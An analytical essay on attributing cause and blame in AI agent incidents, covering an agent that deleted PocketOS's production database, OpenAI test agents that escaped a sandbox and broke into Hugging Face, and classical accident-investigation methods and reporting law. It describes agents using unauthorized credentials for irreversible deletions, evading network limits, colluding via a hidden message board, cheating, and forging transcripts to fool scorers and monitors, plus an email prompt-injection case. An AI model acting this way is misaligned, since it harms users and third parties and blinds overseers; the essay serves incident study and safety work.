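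METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents from the September report. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident.

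By early December 2026, METR had not published findings from its inquiry into Anthropic. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which instead assessed part of an August risk report using only that document, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. AISI has tested Mythos 5 independently, but in a re-creation of AISI's own exercise. All the published replays of the four incidents in Anthropic's tests still come from Anthropic, which trained the models and wrote the prompts.

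## A deleted database and the Hugging Face intrusion: competing attributions

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both incidents, models took harmful actions and safeguards were missing, weak or switched off, and the published accounts emphasize different causes.

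### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote just over 30 hours after the loss. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure supplier. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume with a single call.

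PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning during token creation that the token could also delete production data. The volume held both that data and Railway's backups of it. The newest backup PocketOS could access was three months old, so on Saturday morning car rental firms met customers whose bookings they could not see.

Railway agrees with the main points. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that deletions through the programming interface (API) took effect immediately, while customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. It also recovered the data, using off-site disaster backups according to Particle News' *Claude powered agent wipes PocketOS production database and backups*. An investigator therefore has to explain a long outage, not the permanent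 loss that Crane feared when writing the post.

The deletion and the outage need separate equations, because some factors affected only the second. Let each variable be 1 if the statement is true:

- M: the model issues the delete call.
- K: the agent can find the token.
- S: the token allows the deletion of production volumes.
- A: an approval step stops the call.
- U: PocketOS can undo a deletion.
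- B: PocketOS can reach a recent backup outside the volume.

With D for the deletion and O for an outage of more than a day,

D = M and K and S and not A

O = D and not U and not B

| Change | Deletion (D) | Long outage (O) |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | Yes | Yes |
| The model asks before acting | No | No |
| The token is out of the agent's reach | No | No |
| The token covers web domains only | No | No |
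| An approval step stops the call | No | No |
| The API allows 48 hours to undo | Yes | No |
| A recent backup exists elsewhere | Yes | No |

Each of the model's call, the token's location, its broad permissions and the missing approval step was a but-for cause of the deletion, and therefore of the outage. The lack of an undo period and the placement of the backups were but-for causes only of how long the damage lasted. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so PocketOS would very probably have used an undo period if it had had one. Railway's off-site copies prevented any permanent loss.

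The rows about the token are less certain than the equations make them appear. The agent searched for a credential, and if the one it found had carried too few permissions, it might have looked for another. According to Crane, every Railway token had full permissions, so any other Railway token the agent could find would have worked.

Responsibility for the missing approval step is also disputed, since a confirmation request from either Railway or Cursor would have been enough. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and recommended human approval for privileged operations, but does not say whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. If it had, PocketOS switched off a guardrail that Cursor supplied, which would move some of the responsibility from Cursor to PocketOS.

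### What each party blamed

Crane calls the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and defers the question of how much responsibility the model bears. Crane presents PocketOS almost entirely as a victim and says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is a good answer to a charge of recklessness, but the stored token was still one of the causes.

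Abdelwahab emphasizes the agent's role. The agent found a long-lived token on disk and bypassed Railway's newer protections by calling an old endpoint, while the API did what it had always done for automated scripts. This account is accurate but incomplete, because the API's past behavior is a statistical norm, and Railway had set a better norm by giving dashboard users 48 hours to undo the same action.

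Railway also knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replies that API deletions are immediate and permanent, as the documentation states, and that the undo period covers only deletions made in the dashboard. The documentation gives Railway some defense, since customers could have read it, but it also shows that Railway could have foreseen the danger, which matters more for blame than for causation.

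Outsiders usually picked one cause. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated text, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum opened on Railway's forum, another customer faults PocketOS for leaving a key in a random file. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give an agent access to production. If Crane is right, nobody made that decision, because PocketOS put the agent in staging and it reached production through a token whose permissions the company had not understood.

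Dividing responsibility numerically would not settle the matter, because the shares depend on how the investigator groups the factors. Repairing any one of the six factors would have prevented the long outage, so the Shapley value gives each a sixth. If Railway is responsible for three of them (the token's breadth, the immediate deletion and the placement of the backups), its share is half. But each of the four parties (Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS) could have prevented the outage alone, so if the investigator groups the factors by party first, Railway's share falls to a quarter.

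### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this answer as an admission "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be wary because a chatbot had supplied some of the details.

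Parts of the confession can be checked. The transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had read Railway's documentation. The claim about guessing is less reliable, because the model produced it in reply to an upset user, when the outcome was already clear. It may be a plausible story about why someone would delete the wrong volume, rather than a report of what caused this deletion. In its own incidents, Anthropic found that it had relied too heavily on what its models said they believed.

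The agent also accepted too much blame in its confession. The system rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on the stored history of a code project, unless the user asks for them. A call to delete a volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. Whoever wrote the rule had left a gap. By accepting all the blame, the agent made it look as if it had ignored a sound guardrail, when the guardrail itself was faulty.

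The passage Crane quotes also doesn't mention the search for a token, the token's powers or the lack of an approval step. Even an honest confession would be evidence only about M, not the other five variables. To test whether the guess caused the deletion, an investigator could restart the run just before the call, with a tool result stating that the volume served production. If the agent stopped in most replays, its mistaken belief would be a but-for cause. If it went ahead anyway, its explanation would be wrong.

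When Alexey Grigorev lost a course platform's database earlier in 2026, the origin of the false belief was clearer. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud resources according to a file recording what exists. Grigorev said that file was missing after switching computers, so Terraform treated the existing systems as absent and created duplicates. During the cleanup, the agent loaded an old copy of the file, which listed the production systems, and ran the command that destroys everything listed. Amazon later restored the data.

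The setup mistake was a but-for cause in Grigorev's case, since with the right file in place there would have been no duplicates to clean up. His agent acted on a record that was wrong for its purpose, whereas the PocketOS agent had no record showing that the volume belonged to staging. Grigorev's agent could still have checked what the file listed before destroying anything, and Grigorev could have reviewed the command. The misleading environment explains more of the model's action in his case than in the PocketOS case, but the action was not merely a consequence of the setup.

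### Warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left one another messages on a shared server that supplied their software packages, and they used the same server to get around their network restrictions. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

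Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for the evaluators METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The signs of trouble went back two months, as OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

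| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board's significance |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary |
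| July 4–6 | The server failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and restarted evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the runs and, a day later, connected them with Hugging Face |

By shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

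OpenAI published two accounts of these omissions on August 26, and in only one of them did it accept that it ought to have acted. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, whereas *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

It is less clear which response would have prevented the harm. Stopping the June 27 run would not have been enough by itself, because the July attack came from new runs on a rebuilt server. It would have helped through what OpenAI learned before deciding whether to restart. The July 7 restart was clearly a but-for cause, because no agents could have attacked anyone if the evaluations had stayed paused. Whether the restart was also a fault depends on what OpenAI knew, and by then its responders had already seen agents take over the same server once.

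### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do. As in Anthropic's tests, the classifiers that block hacking would have flagged the exercise itself, so they are a poor candidate for the missing safeguard. Monitors that check a model's written reasoning are a better candidate because they could have run without ending the test. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

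That estimate has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behavior, so the estimate does not describe the monitors it could have switched on in early July. Second, an alert prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. On June 27 a different tool did raise an alert, and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the run continued. The missing monitoring and the weak response may therefore have been a joint cause, like the broken monitor and blocker. Staff might have reacted more firmly after the July 5 discovery, but that is a guess, and testing a monitor cannot confirm it.

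OpenAI also reports that its production scaffold and system prompt can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that held for the agents in July, the bare evaluation setup was an important cause. But OpenAI does not name the model in its description of the test. By July 25, it had stopped running the research model that did most of the damage, so the result may come from other models.

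### How OpenAI and METR divide the causes

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" that had broken out of a highly isolated environment. By August, it had listed four patterns of misalignment: cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and taking on goals from other agents. It also cited missing safeguards and its own weak response to early signs. OpenAI does not say how much each factor contributed, and the technical report calls the episode the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

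The circumstances behind the intrusion were probably not rare, since each had already appeared on a smaller scale. On May 8, an agent in training was given an accidentally impossible task and tried to compromise the same package server to get online. Within days, agents were leaving messages on that server.

The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This association is observational, but it fits the agents' written reasoning, in which many concluded that their task was impossible before they cheated.

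Training makes it harder to separate the model from its environment as causes. OpenAI says that the research model trained while the unintended message board and internet access existed, and that infrastructure probing and serious unauthorized communication increased over a training run that contributed to the model. If training rewarded this behavior, the failure to close those routes in May helped produce the tendency that appeared in July, so the model and the missing response would not be independent causes.

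Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives. OpenAI said in July that the models were seeking test solutions. In an AI-assisted classification of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs, and for about 60% the scorer was the main motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. The false belief was probably a but-for cause of much of the attack, since agents who knew the truth could have submitted the flags and finished, but this does not justify telling models that nobody checks for cheating.

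METR's inquiry cannot divide responsibility between the models and OpenAI, because its terms excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the origin of the behavior in training and OpenAI's response. It covered only the period from June 26, after the first warnings. The inquiry therefore misses the same causes as replay methods that change only the agent's steps. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, which led one commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* to deny that the report was independent at all. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

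The investigators could not replay the runs either. METR had argued in July that a thorough inquiry requires running the models involved and reproducing the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had encrypted the research model and cut off its own researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators had only records to work from.

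### When agents can alter the log

Those records were not entirely reliable. Some agents tried to deceive a scorer they imagined, and found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they missed some at first, and a more skillful forgery would be harder to find.

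OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained outputs that agents had altered. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read a separate record that the tampering did not affect. If they read the same transcripts, the tampering could have misled the safeguards as well as the investigators.

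Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained the access needed to edit it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents edited the board, but cannot rule it out.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but say they might have missed some.

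A false log entry undermines a causal claim more than ordinary noise does. An investigator who applied Halpern's definition to an altered log would hold variables at values they never had, and replaying the log would restore a state that never existed. The errors are also not random, because an agent has most reason to alter the steps that count against it. An investigator therefore cannot treat seven percent as a uniform margin of error for every finding.

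The attribution of the attack to OpenAI's agents does not depend on the transcripts, because Hugging Face's own investigation found OpenAI's server name, and the credentials that OpenAI recovered were ones Hugging Face had already replaced. The finding that hundreds of agents took part also holds despite the 96 altered transcripts. Claims about a single decisive step or the exact mix of motives are much weaker, as are claims that something did not happen. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, which seems right given how rarely agents even considered it, but an attempt could be missing because the logs have gaps.

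### A barrier left open and a barrier overcome

Almost nothing stopped the PocketOS agent once it had the token, while OpenAI's agents got past a barrier by finding flaws that its builders did not know about. This difference might suggest that OpenAI's models bear more of the causal responsibility, and the builders of their sandbox less, than their counterparts in the PocketOS case.

The basic equation does not support this. In both cases the harm required the model's action and a barrier that failed to stop it, so both are but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value gives each a half. The shares can differ when the investigator accounts for how likely a better barrier was to work. Suppose restraint by the model would certainly have prevented the harm, but a stronger sandbox would have done so with probability only 0.6. Mu and Najib's calculation then gives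 the model a share of 0.7 and the sandbox 0.3. A confirmation step that an agent could not complete would almost certainly have saved the PocketOS volume, so its absence has a share of nearly one half.

So a model's ingenuity can reduce the barrier's causal share, but only when the barrier is compared with a better one. OpenAI could also have left the evaluations paused on July 7, and no amount of skill would have let the agents get around that. Their skill therefore doesn't reduce OpenAI's share as operator of the test in the way it can reduce the sandbox's share.

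Blame follows a different rule. The doctrine that a later deliberate act can displace earlier carelessness does not help OpenAI, because a sandbox for hacking tests exists to contain a model that tries to escape. OpenAI had reason to expect an escape attempt and, after June 26, a successful one. Hugging Face and the people whose credentials the agents found also had barriers that failed, but they had no such warning, so they had more reason to be surprised by what the models did. OpenAI also trained those models, so it cannot reduce its responsibility by attributing part of the failure to the model instead of the sandbox.

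## How accident investigators handle missing safeguards and multiple causes

Anthropic, Railway and OpenAI each chose their own way to investigate their incidents. Investigators of plane crashes and chemical explosions have had standard methods for decades, and researchers are now adapting some of these to AI agents. The methods differ in how easily a safeguard that nobody built can count as a cause.

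### Fault trees and the four levels of HFACS

A fault tree puts the loss at the top and breaks it down into the conditions that would produce it, joined by ANDs and ORs. When the monitor and the blocker both failed, for example, the loss required the harmful call AND a gap in the guardrails, which existed if the monitor missed the call OR the blocker was broken. Analysts then find the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of conditions that are together enough for the loss. Here these are the call with the monitor's miss, and the call with the broken blocker. Analysts can also find the smallest groups whose removal would prevent the loss, which are the call alone, or the monitor's miss together with the broken blocker. Testing one guardrail repair at a time would make both repairs look useless, but an engineer with this tree would see that making both would have prevented the loss.

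Fault trees are weaker on preemption. The two identical delete calls would go under the same OR gate, and an ordinary tree cannot record which arrived first. Analysts who attach probabilities to a tree may also multiply them as if safeguards failed independently. On that assumption, two monitors that each miss one bad call in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000, but monitors that read the same misleading reasoning may miss the same calls.

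A missing approval gate can go into the tree as the condition "no approval step", but only if the analyst thinks of it. Engineers usually start from a diagram of the system and ask how each part could fail, so they can miss a part that was never in the design. Leveson (2026) argues more broadly in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that traditional tools treat accidents as chains of component failures, whereas software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended. Railway's interface, for example, was working as intended when it deleted volumes immediately.

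*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to apply fault trees to AI incidents, in which a language model infers candidate causes from incident reports. This could reduce the work of drawing the trees, but the model is unlikely to list a missing approval step as a cause if the report never mentions approval steps.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the aviation industry uses, gives absences a more obvious place. As Ezell and colleagues describe it, HFACS sorts causes into four levels. Applied to the deleted volume, they might look like this:

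| Level | In the deletion |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The model issues the delete call |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The credential covers production as well as test systems |
| Unsafe supervision | The agent runs without anyone to approve permanent deletions |
| Organizational influences | The company has no process for reviewing what agents can access |

An investigator who fills in every level of HFACS will at least ask who was overseeing the agent. But HFACS only sorts findings into categories and does not test whether better supervision would have saved the volume. A diligent investigator could probably find something to write at each level for almost any accident.

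### Losses as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from constraints on how a system may behave, such as "no agent may permanently delete production data without a person's approval". A loss means that something violated a constraint, so the investigator asks what was supposed to enforce it. If nothing was, the investigator can report that absence as a finding without describing it as a component failure.

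CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies STAMP to an accident. The investigator diagrams everyone and everything that controlled the system, including software, operators, managers and regulators. For each controller, the investigator records its responsibilities, the actions it could take, the feedback it received, and its "process model" (its picture of the system's state). In the deletion, the agent's process model might have listed the volume as unused test storage. The investigator would look for the reason, such as the lack of any tool result labeling the volume as production. The investigator would then ask the same questions about the people who chose the credential and those who left out the gate.

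Leveson illustrates the approach with a reactor that exploded in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming the reactor after maintenance when the liquid they used, ethylbenzene, reacted with the catalyst and the pressure rose. A protection system closed as designed to keep liquid out of the exhaust, but this also trapped the gas. No safety device failed before the reactor gave way.

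Many of Leveson's findings therefore concern missing controls. There were too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and the automated system could not stop the process during start-up. Nobody had retested the catalyst after its composition changed. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, but they and the designers all believed that the two substances could not react.

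Leveson developed STAMP, so this is an advocate's account. It also depends on what earlier investigators asked. Leveson could only infer some of management's reasons because the Dutch Safety Board's report did not include them.

CAST counts an omission as a finding only if someone had been assigned responsibility for the missing action. The Queen's failure to water the flowers is not a finding, because nobody made her responsible for them. But the investigator draws the diagram of responsibilities after the accident, and may be tempted to include one that nobody had assigned. The product maker and the customer could each draw a diagram that makes the other responsible for the approval step. Their dispute about norms then becomes a dispute about how to draw the diagram, which CAST does not settle.

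### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

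The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified them as a pedestrian. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the record of earlier movement, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. Uber relied on the operator to step in. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked up about a second before impact.

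The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so these results don't give the probability that the pedestrian would have lived. However, a British research group re-created the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

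The board named one probable cause, several contributing factors, and a number of other findings:

| What could have been different | What the board concluded would have followed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | The operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it | Probable cause |
| Uber assesses risks and oversees its operators properly | No estimate | Contributing factors |
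| The pedestrian does not cross there, or Arizona oversees testing properly | No estimate | Further contributing factors |
| Volvo's braking stays on | It might have prevented the crash or made it less severe | A finding about safety in general |
| A second operator stays in the car | Less risk in testing | A finding about safety in general |

The board's statement of cause does not mention Volvo's braking. In a separate finding, the board concluded that switching the braking off without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and made tests on public roads riskier. That finding is about risk in general, while the finding about the operator is about this crash. Yet the evidence that the braking would have changed the outcome was at least as good as the evidence that an attentive operator would have. An investigator could count the disabled braking as part of Uber's inadequate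 risk assessment, but someone who read only the statement of cause would not learn that Uber's system had switched off one of the car's safeguards.

The statement gives no rule for telling a probable cause from a contributing one. Ranking the causes by how normal they were would explain part of the choice, because the operator broke a company rule against using phones, whereas Uber disabled Volvo's braking to solve a technical problem. But Uber could have solved that problem without disabling the braking. After the crash, it changed its radar's frequency and kept Volvo's braking on. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed video from inside the cars, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Judged by what Uber ought to have done, its omissions were no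 more normal than the operator's.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The board made six recommendations, addressed to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle authorities. None concerned the operator personally, so the board's choice of probable cause did not determine what it wanted to change.

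That choice also does not determine who is liable. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors in Arizona decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The case also suggests that an approval gate might not stop a harmful action. The board cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rare. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless deletions may well approve a harmful one too. An investigator who sets A = 1 in the equation for the deleted volume may be assuming a more attentive reviewer than the company would have had.

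### Where a missing guardrail goes in a framework for agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods like HFACS to AI agents. They group causes into three categories:

- System factors are problems in how developers built the agent, including training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- Contextual factors are problems with the task, the tools or the information the agent had in a particular deployment.
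- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term describes behavior and does not assume a humanlike mind.

In the deletion, the framework classifies the delete call as a cognitive error and the broad credential as a contextual factor, a category that includes tools with more access than a task needs. The missing gate is harder to classify because the detailed list of causes has entries for a scaffold that does not work as intended and for one that works ineffectively, but neither describes a check that nobody intended to build.

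Ezell and colleagues' analysis of a real vulnerability suggests how they would classify a missing safeguard. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues list the scaffold's failures to filter the malicious input and detect the harmful output as system factors. By analogy, if a product ships without an approval gate, the missing gate would be a system factor. But they define system factors as those that stay the same wherever people use the agent, so if the product has a gate and one customer turns it off, its absence would be a contextual factor.

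This split is useful because it roughly matches who could have kept the gate in place. Ezell and colleagues concede that system and context can be hard to separate. An agent's reward function, for example, is part of the system but also encodes a goal that comes from the task. A product whose gate is off by default would be just as hard to classify, since both the maker and the customer could have turned it on.

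The framework also has no equivalent of HFACS's upper two levels. An investigator could record that the scaffold had no gate without asking which manager approved the release or whether anyone had warned against it. In the Tempe investigation, omitting those questions would have left out most of the board's findings about Uber.

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep enough information for an investigator to test each possible cause:

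| Records | Examples | What they could show about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, including guardrails | What the model read before the call, and which checks ran |
| System documentation and access | Model version, random seeds, change logs, access to the system itself | Whether an update removed a gate; what an investigator needs for a replay |
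| Tool information | Permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after, how the agent gained access | What the credential allowed, and who supplied it |

Activity logs help least with omissions, because a gate that never existed leaves no entry. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that companies keep records of their safeguards, the risks they accepted and who had to approve what. Such records could show that someone had considered a gate and decided against it, which matters for blame. Companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements that the developer would store nothing.

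### Whether accidents have a root cause

Many people who study accidents object to searching for a root cause. The physician Richard Cook, an influential figure in resilience engineering (the study of how complex systems cope with trouble), argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is fundamentally wrong. He wrote that a disaster requires several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. The "root" is then the point where the investigator stopped asking why. An investigator of the deleted volume could stop at the call, the credential behind it, the hurried setup behind that, or the budget that caused the hurry.

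A related objection is that naming a root cause stops people from learning. In teaching slides on STAMP, John Thomas describes a 1972 flight on which a DC-10's cargo door blew out and part of the cabin floor collapsed, severing control cables, though the pilot landed safely. Thomas asks students whether they would blame the baggage handler, the pilot, the technology or the manufacturer, and what they would change if they chose the baggage handler. Two years later, the cargo door of another DC-10 blew out near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

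Similarly, according to Entropic Thoughts, a blog that summarizes Leveson's handbook on CAST, root-cause analysis relies on models too simple to give enough understanding. Agents may make the problem worse. Hochstein (2026) predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that companies will let agents repair failing software, and that one day the repairs will worsen an outage before any person intervenes. An investigator looking for the root cause of that outage would probably identify the original fault, even if the agents had done most of the damage.

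Cook argues convincingly against the idea of a single root cause, but investigators can still distinguish factors that contributed to an accident from those that did not. In Tempe, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, poor training, mechanical defects and a slow emergency response. A failure can also contribute without being necessary, as in the case of the two malicious instructions.

Naming one cause of an accident doesn't have to stop people from learning from it, as long as they also fix other problems. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, Uber went back to two operators per car, installed cameras that detect inattention and created a safety department, although the National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Other problems are more likely to go unfixed when the person who writes the report also decides what to repair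 and would rather not change much.

Some decisions require attribution, though not to a single root cause. A court has to decide whether one party's breach made a difference, even if other things did too. A regulator has to know whether an AI system contributed to an accident before deciding whether the developer should have reported it. Engineers have to decide what to repair first. Leveson argues that correcting systemic causes, such as complacency or poor procedures for managing change, prevents the widest range of losses. That may well be true, but a company that could add an approval gate this week might need a year to change its culture.

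Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare argue that investigators should leave blame aside because it "is for the courts" and prevents people from understanding what happened. US law helps separate investigation from blame in transport accidents by keeping the safety board's reports out of damages suits. An AI company that investigates itself usually has no comparable protection, so its lawyers have a reason to object to a frank list of missing safeguards. Extending the protection to these companies' reports might make them more candid, but people harmed by an agent would then have to prove causation without what may be the best available evidence.

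### What the law asks for

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because indirect causes count, an agent's provider cannot avoid reporting an incident merely by pointing to a customer's missing gate as a more immediate cause.

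Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. A provider therefore can't wait for a full causal analysis before reporting. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which would help anyone who needs to replay a run on the original version.

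These duties have limited effect for now. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even after those dates, Article 73 would probably not cover the agent that deleted the volume, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include general coding and storage work.

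Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. Ezell and colleagues quote the code's third draft, which called for a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to an incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". The final code of July 2025 keeps the analysis and adds the model's inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. This wording covers a filter that missed an instruction more clearly than a gate that nobody built, because a missing gate does not help to generate a delete call and cannot fail or be circumvented. A developer that followed the wording narrowly could describe the model's mistake in detail and leave out the missing gate.

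The forms companies fill in also shape what they report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template begins with questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definite root causes for the final report. The OECD's proposed framework includes a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. None of these questions, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, is about which safeguard was missing.

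California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some types of incident count only if they cause harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Another type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if it harms nobody, so they don't have to trace a causal link to an injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

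Reporting duties do not decide who has to pay. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, people generally have no duty to prevent harm they did nothing to create, so a claim over an omission needs a specific duty to act. That duty can come from a contract, a special relationship or having created the danger. For example, a gardener hired to water someone's plants has a duty to water them, while the Queen does not. The claimant must also show that the defendant breached the duty and that the missing act would have prevented the loss.

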